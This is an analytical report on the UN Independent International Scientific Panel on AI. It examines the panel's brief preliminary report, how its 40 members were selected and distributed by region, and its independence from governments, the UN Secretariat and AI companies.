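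This was a sensible answer to the problem Oweke had described nine days earlier. The members had found a way to divide the work and combine the results without waiting for governments to set rules. But the extra jobs relied on volunteers, and people whose employers give them time and assistants can volunteer more easily than people with heavy teaching loads and poor internet connections. AEI's concern about experts in the global South therefore applies to work inside the Panel as well as to recruitment. The co-chairs praised everyone's commitment, but that is little evidence of how evenly the work was divided.

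The members also had help. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI credits three people from the United Nations University with editing and drafting support, and lists nine rapporteurs from five other UN bodies. The members probably saved more work by using the International AI Safety Report, an earlier assessment that Bengio chaired. Ressa told the Assembly that the Panel had "relied upon" that report's synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. Ignoring such a recent synthesis would have been odd, but the more heavily the members rely on it, the less governments can treat the two reports as separate opinions, and any gaps in the earlier report are likely to reappear in the Panel's.

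### Paying for the next retreat

Bengio called the Madrid meeting "an unequivocal success" and told delegates that more in-person meetings would be vital. He then asked them to "continue funding such initiatives", which he called necessary.

His account supports Oweke's worry about a panel that meets mostly online. The members had met by video for seven weeks before Madrid, but they still needed three days in person to settle the report's structure and scope. Bengio thought the meeting also set the tone for the drafting that followed. If he is right, travel money affects the quality of the report.

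AEI and Chatham House were right that the Panel's funding would be precarious. In the preliminary report, the Secretariat thanks three governments and a private fund, without whom the Panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". The UN's general finances had improved slightly the day before the launch. Guterres told reporters that the Assembly had changed a rule that required the UN to return unspent money to member states even when they had never paid it in. The change is a trial, though, and probably does little for work that depends on donations.

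### A short report on a wide subject

The preliminary report has four parts. In the first, the members define AI and explain why governments need an independent assessment now. The second sets out eight broad findings on subjects such as the concentration of AI development and the spread of AI agents. The third has a chapter for each of the seven working groups, with a main takeaway, a list of key points and sometimes a case study. The last part covers gaps in the evidence, the limits of the mandate and what the members plan to do next.

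All this takes up 58 numbered pages, of which only 39 are the assessment itself, including the executive summary. The seven working groups share 18 pages. Economic implications get about one page and the chapter on science, health, education and agriculture about two, although both subjects also come up elsewhere. This brevity may help busy ministers. But according to Ressa, forecasts of AI's economic effect differ by an order of magnitude, and one page is not enough to explain why economists disagree so much or whose assumptions look better.

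The references show signs of haste. The list has 386 entries but fewer sources, because many appear more than once. One report from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, is listed three times. Two neighbouring entries on African languages in healthcare have different authors and titles but the same web address, so at least one of them must be wrong. A disclaimer at the front describes the members' agreement as "broad, but not unilateral", where they presumably meant "unanimous". These slips are small, but another round of review would normally catch them, and they give critics an easy way to question the rest.

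Translation also lagged. Around the launch, the website of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI offered the executive summary in all six official UN languages but the full report only in English and French, so officials who read neither language had only the summary.

The members were open about what they could not conclude. They list seven areas where the evidence is too uneven or thin:

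- whether productivity gains on particular tasks will add up to gains for whole economies
- what AI will do to jobs
- how much AI could help non-state groups misuse chemical and biological technology
- how much energy, water and minerals AI uses over its whole life cycle
- the effects of the global supply chain, from mining to the disposal of hardware
- whether existing tools for governing AI work in practice
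- how people's dealings with AI add up over time to effects on whole societies

Some of these gaps would remain even if the members worked for the Panel full-time. Bengio said at the launch that studies of AI and jobs typically take a year or two, by which time the technology has moved on. Nobody can properly compare the environmental footprints of AI systems until companies report them to a common standard. It would be unfair to blame the Panel if such gaps remain in 2027. The supply chain is a better test of the members' capacity, because they say only that it needs further investigation, and they could do some of that by reading existing research.

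In its July press release, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) called the 39-page report "initial work", which was more honest than calling it comprehensive. But it also means that, in their first year, the members did not produce the full annual assessment that Oweke had called a tall order.

A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, dated 6 July, was more generous. It said the report's true value was the high degree of scientific consensus that experts from different countries and disciplines had reached in a very short time, and called the result a template that others could expand and revise. This is a fair judgment of the members' ability to work together, which was far from certain in February. But the quick consensus is weak evidence of depth, because a group can agree faster when it has only a page to fill.

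### What the 2027 report will test

Forty strangers working mostly online produced a readable survey of a very large field by July, using methods they made up along the way. Their first report is enough to dismiss the most basic doubt, that they would fail to produce anything useful. It is harder to tell whether they can add the review and coverage that the report lacked and still finish within a year.

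The panel's members have about ten months for the assessment, from the release of the preliminary report to the opening of the second Global Dialogue on 3 May 2027. Half of that time had passed by early December. However, the members start with working groups and an editorial process already in place.

The *International AI Safety Report* took about as long as the Panel has, which suggests that the timetable is possible. According to the UK government's page on the report, the UK announced it in November 2023, an interim version came out in May 2024, and the full report followed in January 2025, 14 months after the announcement. The Panel's members will have had almost 15 months between their appointment and the second Dialogue. However, the earlier report covered only the safety of advanced AI, whereas the Panel has to cover subjects ranging from farming to elections.

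The largest remaining gap is outside review. The members describe the preliminary report as a foundation for wider consultation with external experts, and Bengio told the Assembly that they might set up a mechanism for it. This would partly replace the review that the IPCC and IPBES get from their long cycles. It would also take up weeks that the members need for drafting, because they would have to read the comments and revise the text.

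Governments keep asking the Panel for more work. At the June briefing, the European Union pointed out that AI develops faster than an annual cycle and asked what the Panel could provide between reports. It suggested nine subjects for thematic briefs, from education to cybersecurity, and promised a longer list of questions in writing. The G77 asked how the Panel would approach technology transfer and new forms of finance. The members have encouraged such requests to some extent, writing in July that they were ready to take on new tasks from member states. Without extra staff or money, each new task takes time from the annual report.

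The briefs show that the Panel can move quickly. Members published the first, on loss of control, less than three months after the incident that prompted it, which partly answers Chatham House's question about raising the alarm. A second, on AI capacity-building, followed in November. *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a page from the UN Innovation Network, summarises the second brief's main finding, that countries have more than one route to AI capacity and do not all need to build frontier models. The page also describes how countries can work with native speakers to create tests of how well AI systems perform in their languages. This practical step is closer to what the G77 had asked for, though still short of a recommendation.

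Thematic briefs can come out quickly, but Oweke notes that they receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released the September brief as an "advance unedited version". Less scrutiny seems acceptable for a warning about a recent incident, provided that readers know which kind of document they have. The annual report has to meet a higher standard because governments will use it as a reference for longer and on more subjects.

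Even if the 2027 report is good, the members will have to start on another almost immediately. Their terms run until February 2029, so they will probably write the 2028 report too. Two or three unpaid meetings a week may be bearable for four months before a deadline, but that pace is much harder to keep up for three years.

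## How the members were chosen and whom they represent

The panel's unpaid members had answered a public advertisement. Resolution 79/325 required the Secretary-General to publish selection criteria, invite applications and recommend 40 people for the General Assembly to appoint. In April, Fair Observer still listed "How were the AI Panel's experts chosen?" among its practical questions. By then the UN had published the rules and the main steps, but much less about how its reviewers narrowed thousands of applicants to 40.

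### From open call to appointment

Governments had argued over the selection rules. Under a UN (2025) draft from June, no more than two members could share a nationality, and the Secretary-General had to consider nominations from governments and others. The UN (2025) draft of 17 July had neither provision, only a limit of two members per affiliation. In the final text, governments kept the affiliation limit and restored both the nationality limit and the requirement to consider their nominations.

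Oweke writes that developing countries wanted a larger role in nominating experts, while the Global North, roughly the richer industrialised countries, opposed any channel for government influence. The final wording looks like a compromise, since governments could nominate candidates but the Secretary-General only had to give them "due consideration". Iran wanted more government control, declaring that selection "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States", according to *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger* (Rahimi-Midani, 2025).

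The UN accepted applications from 25 September to 31 October 2025. Its *Open Call for Candidates* (2025) required applicants to submit a form and a CV of up to three pages, in English. Anyone who didn't submit both was ineligible, so a government's nominee apparently had to apply like everyone else. The UN wanted people from three broad areas: AI, its applications in science, industry and digital life, and related fields such as ethics, public policy and international law. UN employees could not serve.

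The criteria were outstanding expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and balance by geography and gender. The Secretary-General also had to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development.

About 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, or about 65 for each of the 40 places. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the applications, according to Guterres, who sent his list to the Assembly on 4 February. Lennon reported that day, in *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*, that Gill said the 40 were chosen for their globally recognised expertise in AI, with geography and gender also playing a part. The list had 19 women and 21 men.

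The Assembly voted on the list as a whole on 12 February. A government that objected to one person could therefore vote against all 40 or abstain, but could not reject that person alone.

### What the UN has disclosed about the screening

Anyone can look up the criteria, the application questions, the three reviewing bodies and the members' short biographies. But neither the call nor the United Nations' FAQ explains how the reviewers scored applications, how many people they shortlisted, or how they chose when the most expert candidate would not improve the geographical balance. They also don't break down the applicants by region or identify which of the 40 members had a government's backing.

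There were so many applicants that most places must have had several well-qualified candidates, so the criteria alone could hardly have determined the list. The UN has not explained how it chose among those candidates.

AP (2026) reported that the United States, which also opposed the Panel on other grounds, complained about "the non-transparent way" the UN had chosen it. The G77, which supported the Panel, had also asked for transparency. In the *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), Uruguay's delegate recalled that the bloc had always wanted a transparent, inclusive and merit-based process, and welcomed the list of members. Mexico praised the "profound sense of reflection and diligence" behind the list, according to the United Nations. This approval is weak evidence about the process, though, because governments that like a list have little reason to ask how it was chosen.

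Guterres called the review "independent". It may well have been independent of governments, but all three reviewers belong to the UN system and one is Gill's own office. The UN could answer some of the criticism by publishing the number of applicants and shortlisted candidates by region, gender and field, without naming anyone it turned down.

### What governments said about the members

Ukraine was the only state to single out a member when the Assembly made the appointments. Its representative had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated and saw a potential conflict of interest in the expert's links to Russian institutions, including a management post at a leading state-owned bank. AP identified the expert as Andrei Neznamov, a specialist in AI regulation and ethics. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists Neznamov as a managing director at Sberbank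 and chair of Russia's national AI ethics commission, so the dispute is mainly about whether someone who holds those jobs can serve in a personal capacity. Ukraine abstained on the list but supported the creation of the Panel.

China wanted the panel's members as a group to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". It also wanted their reports and working methods to reflect the needs of countries in different regions and at different stages of development. Iran said that the "voice of developing countries must be heard".

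Cyprus, speaking for the European Union and several other countries, urged the members to uphold the scientific excellence and independence on which the Panel's legitimacy would depend. The United Kingdom asked them to agree on and publish procedures for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion. Governments were applying different tests of legitimacy, so a rigorous report that offered little to countries without an AI industry could satisfy the United Kingdom but disappoint China.

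The members formally represent no country or group of countries, but governments still look for their own nationals on the list. In June the UAE Mission to the UN (2026) said it was "very proud" that Tuka Alhanai was a member. According to UN Transcripts, Poland and Brazil also welcomed the inclusion of their citizens.

### Counting the Global South

The sharpest criticism of the membership came from Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, a magazine article by someone who had worked at the International Atomic Energy Agency. By the author's count, more than two thirds of the members came from the Global North or held a second nationality there. The author also wrote that most had studied at elite universities in North America and Europe, and that most worked for Northern institutions or multinational technology companies. Ressa, by contrast, told the General Assembly in June that the Global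 South was "very well represented".

The published list gives one nationality and a short biography for each member, which allows a rough check. The table below sorts the members into the UN's five regional groups, first by nationality and then by the country of their main employer. For members with several jobs, the second count uses the job that appears to be their main one. Ressa counts under the Philippines, for Rappler, although she also teaches at Columbia University in New York. Tegawendé Bissyandé counts under Luxembourg, where he is a professor, although he co-founded an AI centre in Burkina Faso. Haitao Song counts under China, based on AP's report of a workplace in Shanghai. Four other biographies do not make the country of employment clear.

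| UN regional group | By nationality | By main workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 8 | 3 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 | 8 |
| Eastern Europe | 3 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 | 2 |
| Western Europe and Others | 15 | 21 |
| Unclear | 0 | 4 |

The last regional group includes the United States, Canada, Australia, Israel and Türkiye. "Global South" has no official definition, but one reasonable definition covers Africa, Latin America and the Caribbean, and the Asia-Pacific group without Japan and South Korea. By that definition, half of the 40 members are nationals of the Global South. But of the 36 members whose country of work is clear, only 11 work there, and 25 (69%) work in the Global North.

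So Ressa's claim is easiest to defend by nationality, and the Envoy author's proportion by workplace. The trouble is that the author claimed to be counting origin and nationality. To reach more than two thirds that way, at least seven of the 20 Southern members would need a second nationality in the North. That is possible, but the UN's list does not give second nationalities and the article has no breakdown. The author also wrote that the members come from 40 countries. The list has 37 nationalities, because the United States, China and Germany have two members each. (Ressa's figure, in June, was 33 countries.)

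Ressa may also have meant influence in the Panel's debates, which members can have wherever they work. She made the remark while describing those debates, in which, she said, the "global majority" had a deep voice and pressed the Panel to look for AI's opportunities. Half the seats is still less than the Global South's share of UN membership, since the G77 alone has 134 of the 193 member states.

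The Envoy author's main argument holds up better than the number. At the nuclear agency, the author had seen officials from developing countries in senior posts while their home countries lacked trained specialists and research funding. Talented people went north to study and found it hard to return because of weak infrastructure and poor career prospects at home. The author thought the Panel was repeating this pattern, with inclusion depending on "individual mobility rather than systemic capacity".

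The African members fit this description quite well. Four of the eight work in Europe or North America and three work in Africa, including one at a Microsoft laboratory in Kenya. The eighth, Awa Bousso Dramé, runs a company whose location her biography does not give. Funding can also come from the North. IDRC, Canada's development research agency, says that three of the panel's 40 members are research partners in an AI programme it runs with the British foreign office.

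People who work abroad can still have ties to home. Ressa told the Assembly that many members are "hybrid", living in one country and moving between several, and Bissyandé's centre in Burkina Faso is a good example. A Senegalese professor at Princeton may know a lot about Senegal, but she is less likely to face the shortages of computing power and data that a colleague in Dakar deals with every week.

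The author also suspected that gender balance at the nuclear agency hid a geographical imbalance. Most of the Panel's women (11 of 19) are nationals of the Global South, but five of those 11 work in North America or Europe, compared with one of the nine Southern men. The Panel may therefore have reached near parity partly by drawing on women who had moved abroad, though the numbers are too small to support a general conclusion.

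The argument about the February vote is much weaker. Many small island states and smaller African countries took no part, which the author read as quiet dissatisfaction. But small missions may have had nobody free that afternoon, and some states may have lost their vote, which happens when a country's unpaid UN contributions reach two years' worth. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had just paid enough to get below that threshold.

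### What balance costs and what it adds

Before the selection, Rahimi-Midani warned that the limit of two members per nationality might shut out world-class researchers, especially those with dual nationality or several institutional ties. The limit seems to have excluded less expertise than feared, at least among researchers based in the United States. Seven members have their main job there, although the Panel has only two US nationals, Vipin Kumar, who works on data mining, and Martha Palmer, a linguist. The other five are citizens of Senegal, Iran, Latvia, Saint Kitts and Nevis, and Italy.

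Because some members from the South work in the United States, the Panel kept much of its access to American research but represents the South less fully than its members' nationalities suggest. China did not benefit in the same way, because the only two members who work there are Chinese nationals.

The affiliation limit allows a university as many members as a country may have by nationality, and Princeton and ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, each have two. The limit does not apply to wider professional networks, and four of the 40 members are from ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers.

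The mix of disciplines is narrower than the UN's publicity implied. Guterres mentioned public health, childhood development and human rights, and Ressa told the Assembly that the members included physicists, philosophers, doctors, lawyers and economists. The members' biographies suggest that most are computer scientists. There is one philosopher, Mark Coeckelbergh, and one member who trained as a physician, Bilal Mateen. The only biography that mentions a career in economics is that of Leslie Teo, a former chief economist at GIC, Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, who now leads work on a language model. None mentions law or agriculture. The biographies are short and leave things out, but the Panel probably depends on one or two people for each of several subjects, and it is less likely to catch their mistakes than mistakes in machine learning.

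One alternative was to separate representation from expertise. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would have put 40 member states on an advisory council and 15 to 20 technical experts on a separate committee, with four working groups. The experts' nationalities would then have mattered less. But governments would have had a formal place inside the Panel, which the Global North had refused to accept, and the scientists could have come from even fewer countries.

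Geographical balance can also improve the science. At the June briefing, the European Union asked how the Panel would capture AI's effects in developing countries, where data are scarcer, and Uganda asked how it would use African datasets and expertise. Some members know this work first-hand. Vukosi Marivate, at the University of Pretoria, co-founded Masakhane, a research community for African languages, and Teo leads SEA-LION, a family of open-source language models for Southeast Asia. A panel of the 40 most cited AI researchers might well have included neither of them.

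Even so, the members have little research from developing countries to draw on, as Indonesia pointed out. Indonesia encouraged the Panel to work with more researchers in the Global South and add regional case studies. The members could start on this through informal consultations before the next round of appointments.

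## Independence from governments and from the UN

Once the General Assembly had appointed the 40 members, governments had no formal say over what they wrote. Oweke sees this as part of a dilemma facing every body that assesses science for governments. Scientists need to be free to publish evidence that governments find uncomfortable, so too much government involvement can damage their credibility, but complete isolation can make their findings irrelevant to the people who have to act on them. Oweke thinks institutions that miss this balance, or fail to keep it over time, "lose authority and wither".

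A panel too close to governments might describe job losses so cautiously that no finance minister could object. But without enough contact with governments, it might explain in detail how language models work when ministers need evidence on whether retraining schemes help people find jobs.

### How governments argued over their own role

In the 2025 negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a limited role in guiding the Panel's administration and governance. According to Oweke, the Global North "fervently opposed" both this and developing countries' bid for a larger role in nominations. Oweke had represented one side, but the successive drafts broadly support his account.

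Spain and Costa Rica issued the zero draft, the first full text of the resolution, on 19 March 2025. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue*, the Secretary-General would have appointed 20 experts to run the work, and the Assembly would have elected a 40-member advisory committee to contribute to it. Committee members would have served in a personal capacity, but Assembly elections are political contests. In Derechos Digitales' *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue*, civil society groups objected to this "government-centric approach" and asked for safeguards against corporate capture and state dominance.

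The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* timetable lists five readings of that text, after which the next draft gave governments a larger role. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the Assembly that would have met twice a year. Governments would have met there to hear from the Panel, discuss its work and give it input. They would also have elected half of the committee that chose the Panel's members. This looks very much like the light link that Oweke says developing countries wanted.

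Spain and Costa Rica dropped the Plenary after 20 days, in a new draft they sent to delegations on 4 June. Their covering letter, published by the United Nations (2025), described some of the changes as "bridging proposals" for areas where governments disagreed. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that the draft also made explicit that the Panel's report must be non-prescriptive and listed independence among the Panel's guiding principles. In place of the Plenary, the co-chairs would hold one dialogue a year with the whole Assembly, which the final resolution changed to up to two.

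Global Partners Digital (2025), a group that works on human rights in digital policy, by contrast called this draft a "clear regression" with a "more state-centric" way of appointing members, because it also removed the separate appointment committee. Both this description and the view that the draft reduced the role of states are fair, since governments lost the body that could have let them supervise the Panel but kept the vote on who joined it.

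When the Assembly adopted the resolution in August, Iraq stressed sovereignty, equity and transparency on behalf of the G77. The delegate said the bloc's "considerable flexibility" did not mean it had given up its core priorities. Denmark, speaking for the European Union, recalled that the EU had consistently put the Panel's scientific independence first, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. The EU's side had largely prevailed on the question of supervision.

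### How the climate panel involves governments

Governments help set the IPCC's questions and review its drafts, but the hardest bargaining comes at the end, when delegates must agree on the wording of the summary for policymakers line by line. Oweke points out that experts remain responsible for assessing the evidence and drafting the report. However, the summary is the part that ministers are most likely to read.

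According to *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025), a United Nations University policy brief, line-by-line approval secures political support from all 195 participating governments, since a government that has accepted every line cannot easily dismiss the summary later. The IPCC's assessments became the scientific foundation for the Paris Agreement on climate change. But Velasco and colleagues also note that approval is slow, that it brings political negotiation into a scientific document, and that governments may influence what the summary emphasises or softens. Tucker and colleagues call this the IPCC's most serious independence problem, ahead of funding.

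A consensus rule also gives each government a lot of leverage, because one determined delegation can hold up a sentence. That would be awkward for AI, where most of the leading developers are in two countries. The governments that benefit from the concentration of computing power would have to agree to any finding that it is dangerous.

The Panel has no such procedure. Resolution 79/325 does not provide for a plenary, an approval step or a right for governments to comment on drafts. The co-chairs hear governments' views in the Assembly, but the Panel's members decide how to respond.

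Tucker and colleagues wrote in July that it was unclear whether the Panel's reports faced "state filtering" like the IPCC's, or whether the Panel set its own agenda. The evidence so far suggests that there is no filter. The Panel states in its preliminary report that it "exercised full discretion" over what to include, and Bengio told the Assembly in June that the members chose their own themes. Even without an approval step, however, nothing in the resolution stops a member from informally showing a draft to a friendly government, or a government from asking to see one.

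Governments also have slower forms of leverage. The Assembly can decide the Panel's future just a few months after the first full annual report is due, and the resolution does not say whether members can serve a second term. If they can, they would presumably need another recommendation from the Secretary-General and another vote. Members who wanted a second term, or wanted the Panel to survive, would have a reason not to offend too many governments. This leverage is much weaker than a veto over wording, but it would be harder for outsiders to detect.

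The Panel does not fully control when it publishes. Tucker and colleagues point out that its reports have to be ready for the Global Dialogue, and governments set the dates of that meeting. The pressure to publish before the members are ready is therefore political in origin, even if no government comments on the contents.

### The case for giving states a vote

Some academics wanted governments to have a formal role in approving the Panel's work. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, argued that "mechanisms of indirect political influence" would make countries more likely to see the work as relevant. They also argued that governments that had supported a report would publicize it more and increase its effect on policy.

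History gives them some support. Velasco and colleagues describe an international assessment of agricultural science by more than 400 experts between 2005 and 2008. The experts favoured farming methods based on ecology and criticised industrial agriculture. Several major countries, including the United States, Canada and Australia, rejected the result despite its rigour. Velasco and colleagues attribute this to economic interests and entrenched policies, both of which also affect AI.

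Under the Oxford plan by Morse and colleagues, the Assembly would elect the advisory council's 40 states for three-year terms. Each region would have three or four reserved seats, and the leading AI countries would always have a place by custom. The council would meet three times a year and approve both the list of experts and the annual report. Its power over the report would work like this:

1. The experts' draft would be the default text.
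2. Any state on the council could add a footnote recording its disagreement, much as countries can attach reservations to a treaty.
3. Changing the text itself would take a two-thirds majority, or 27 of the 40 states.
4. The council would try to adopt the final report by consensus, but two-thirds would be enough.

This would avoid the worst feature of the IPCC's procedure, since a state that disliked a sentence could object in a footnote but could not block it on its own. Councils of this size have precedents in the International Atomic Energy Agency, which has a board of 35 states, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which has a council of 36 that appoints its technical experts.

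The plan was also stricter than the UN's about experts, and would have barred anyone currently working for a government or company from the main expert committee. That would have excluded several of the Panel's present members, including Neznamov, who works for a state-owned bank, and probably Lu, who works for Australia's national science agency. The plan aimed to confine political interests to the council, where everyone could see them.

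The problem with the plan is that 27 governments could overrule the experts on a scientific question. Governments would have more power than they have in the IPCC, because the council could rewrite the annual report itself, not only a summary of it. If all 40 states voted, 14 could block the report.

The voting arithmetic also helps explain the Global North's resistance. The G77 makes up slightly more than two-thirds of the UN's membership. If the council's seats reflected that share, the bloc would hold about 28 of them, enough to amend the report without outside votes. Its members would not always vote together, but richer countries had little reason to take that risk.

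The council would have no vote on the working groups' published reports, a less noticeable part of the plan that offers better protection than the voting threshold. Readers could compare these reports with the annual report, so governments could not remove an inconvenient finding from the annual report without the public being able to see the change.

### The case for distance

Velasco and colleagues favour the UN's choice of an independent expert panel for AI because its members stay out of policymaking but can still "diagnose" what is happening. One of their main examples is the UN Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation, which the Assembly created in 1955. Its experts assess the sources and effects of radiation and leave safety standards to others, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency. Velasco and colleagues credit this separation with helping the committee keep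 its scientific authority for nearly 70 years.

The radiation committee is weaker support for distance from governments than it first appears, because it consists of 31 designated states, each of which nominates experts. It shows that scientists can keep their authority when they do not regulate, but not that they need to keep governments out. The IPCC has also been very influential with governments participating. Like the radiation committee, the Oxford plan would have kept assessment separate from regulation.

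Velasco also heads AI policy at the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which coordinates the Panel's Secretariat. The brief gives its authors' own views, but its endorsement of the arrangement comes partly from an insider.

The Panel's September brief on the OpenAI incident provides a better argument. A council of states would probably have taken longer than the members did to approve the brief, and might have softened it, since the company is American and the United States would have had a seat under the Oxford plan. Morse and colleagues' design might have coped with this case because it allowed quick reports without a council vote, but a procedure like the IPCC's almost certainly would not have.

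A drawback of the Panel's distance from governments is that it responds to them only if its members choose to. So far they seem willing. Their second brief was on capacity-building, the subject that China and the G77 had pressed for. Most countries cannot build or inspect advanced AI systems, and capacity-building was already part of one working group's remit in June. These facts explain the choice more simply than political pressure does, although it could also be a sign of pressure. A panel that ignored the subject would be the kind that Oweke warns about, independent but of little use to most governments.

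### Who runs the Secretariat

Oweke worries that the UN itself could influence the Panel, more because of rivalry among UN bodies than because of ideology. Several of these bodies have clashing mandates on AI and digital policy and compete for shrinking donations. Oweke writes that they lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates at one another's expense and give advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. Whichever body supported the Panel could gain standing from it and might be tempted to steer it towards subjects that suited its own programmes.

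By his account, governments therefore wanted the UN to provide administration and logistics, but not to advise on the Panel's procedures or the content of its reports. They were also unwilling to put the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in charge of the Secretariat, and preferred to draw on the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which brings together the UN bodies that work on AI.

The drafts fit this account too. The zero draft named the digital office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO as the bodies that would support the Panel. The draft of 4 June replaced the three names with a general reference to capacities across the UN system. The UN General Assembly's third revision, later that month, added the Inter-Agency Working Group, and the final resolution kept it.

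Yet the three bodies that governments had removed from the text now supply staff to the Secretariat, which the digital office coordinates. This does not break the resolution, which left it to the Secretary-General to arrange "appropriate Secretariat support". But if Oweke is right about what governments intended, Guterres set up something very close to the version they had dropped.

The digital office also does most of the Secretariat's everyday work. The preliminary report lists eight people under coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications, and all eight and their head, Amandeep Gill, are from that office. Staff from the other two bodies appear only among the nine rapporteurs, a title for people who usually record and summarise discussions. The list does not explain what the rapporteurs did for the Panel, which matters because a person who writes up a long meeting can affect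 which points are kept in the record.

The same three bodies, together with Guterres's executive office, also form the secretariat of the Global Dialogue, according to the United Nations (2026). This makes the Panel and the Dialogue easier to coordinate, but it also means that the people who help scientists prepare their findings work for the same organisations as those who help governments decide what to discuss. Tucker and colleagues want "a clear firewall" between the Panel's scientific work and its Secretariat because the digital office has a policy mandate of its own. They think disclosure can reveal influence but that limiting it requires structural separation.

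Guterres's public remarks strengthen their argument. At the July launch he called the Panel "fully independent", according to the United Nations. He then drew what he called a single lesson, that countries and their citizens lose influence over where AI leads the longer it develops without common rules. He told governments "do not wait", according to the UN transcript. The non-prescriptive rule binds the Panel and not the Secretary-General, so he was entitled to say this. But a government that opposes new AI rules could easily hear the report and the appeal as one message, especially when both came from the same press conference.

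The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety* sets out the procedures for the International AI Safety Report, including the role of its secretariat. The secretariat recruits the writers, subject to the chair's final decision, collects comments from the advisory panel, coordinates the resulting edits and advises on making the report suitable for policymakers. This gives it a larger part in the text than the UN says its own staff have, but because the procedures are published, readers can judge whether that part is too large.

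### Which protections are in writing

Some of the Panel's protections are formal. Resolution 79/325 requires members to serve in a personal capacity and disclose conflicts of interest, and it excludes UN employees. Members also have the status of UN "experts on mission", which gives them duties under the *Regulations Governing the Status, Basic Rights and Duties of Officials*, which the General Assembly adopted in 2002. According to the preliminary report, each member has promised not to seek or accept instructions about the work from any government or other source.

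Under this promise, a member who took orders from a government would breach their duty. The promise is less useful against subtler influence, since someone who works for a state body may know what their employer would like to read without being told. It also does not forbid governments from trying to influence members.

The Panel has also begun to separate its staff's scientific work from UN control. According to a note under the staff list, the three editors from the United Nations University report to the Panel on content and language, "to ensure scientific independence", and to their university on administrative matters. They still have to follow the Secretariat's timetable and share what they produce. The note does not mention the rapporteurs or the digital office's staff, so it covers only three of the people who worked on the report.

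The UN clearly commits in its FAQ not to direct the Panel's scientific work or review its findings, but the resolution contains no equivalent. The FAQ also allows the Secretariat to provide "substantive support" when the Panel asks for it. That is more than the administrative and logistical role that Oweke says governments had in mind, and it could cover anything from finding a paper to drafting a chapter. The Panel's members could remove much of the doubt by adopting and publishing rules on what staff may do. They don't need the Assembly's approval to do this.

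Neither Oweke nor Tucker and colleagues give an example of a government or UN office changing a finding. Tucker and colleagues say the gaps they found in disclosure are "not evidence of capture". The most serious public allegation of outside ties, in Ahmed's *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (2026), concerns donors who financed AI companies. Ressa's remark that members had resisted a pull from governments comes closest to testimony about political pressure, but as a co-chair she would have found it hard to say that they had given in.

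The lack of a documented case of interference is only partly reassuring, because outsiders would be unlikely to find one. Tucker and colleagues asked the Panel to publish summaries of its meetings, records of its deliberations, the evidence it receives and its responses to expert feedback. Publishing successive drafts would help even more, because readers could see when a finding had disappeared and ask the members why.

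## Independence from AI companies and donors

Governments disagreed about how much say they should have over the Panel, but Oweke reports wide agreement that it needed protection from big technology companies. These companies fund much of the world's AI research, and Oweke argues that this funding steers researchers towards commercial uses of AI and away from its effects on society. Oweke describes the Panel as the first global institution to try to fill this gap.

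Company money could reach the Panel in three ways. Some members work for technology companies. Others may depend on a company or a wealthy funder through a grant, a second job or their own business. Donors also pay for the Panel itself. These call for different remedies. For example, a member with a conflict of interest can sit out a discussion, but that doesn't address the risk that a donor will refuse to pay for the next meeting.

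### Members with company jobs

Oweke counted four panel members whose main jobs are at big US technology firms. The biographies on the panel's website support this, and the table below lists those four first. The biographies also link seven other members to companies, not counting Ressa's news site, Rappler.

| Member | Company | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Microsoft | Leads the AI for Good Lab in Kenya |
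| Joëlle Barral | Google DeepMind | Leads AI research and healthcare innovation |
| Maximilian Nickel | Meta | Research director |
| Silvio Savarese | Salesforce | Chief scientist; also a professor at Stanford |
| Andrei Neznamov | Sberbank | Managing director |
| Román Orús | Multiverse Computing | Co-founder and chief scientist; also a professor |
| Awa Bousso Dramé | CoastGIS | Chief executive |
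| Tuka Alhanai | Ghamut | Founding partner; also leads university research |
| Vukosi Marivate | Lelapa AI | Co-founder; main post at the University of Pretoria |
| Piotr Sankowski | MIM Solutions | Co-founder; also a professor |
| Jian Wang | Alibaba Cloud | Founder; now directs Zhejiang Lab |

Someone with a narrow idea of "big tech" might count three members rather than four, because Salesforce sells business software and is much smaller than Microsoft, Google or Meta.

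None of the 11 biographies mentions a job at OpenAI or Anthropic, but the Panel does write about some members' employers. The preliminary report totals the capital spending of five companies, including Microsoft, Google and Meta. Microsoft has also invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, which the September brief focuses on.

The UN did not hide these jobs. *UN unveils independent panel on AI* (2026), published in Pakistan by Dawn, identified Barral's and Tadesse's employers two days after Guterres put forward the names.

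Some company ties were hard to avoid. The UN advertised the posts as unpaid, so every member needs an income from elsewhere, and many leading AI researchers work in industry. These researchers also know how developers build and test their systems, which outsiders often cannot see. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative proposed a ban on experts from industry, which would have excluded Nickel, one of the Panel's few alignment specialists.

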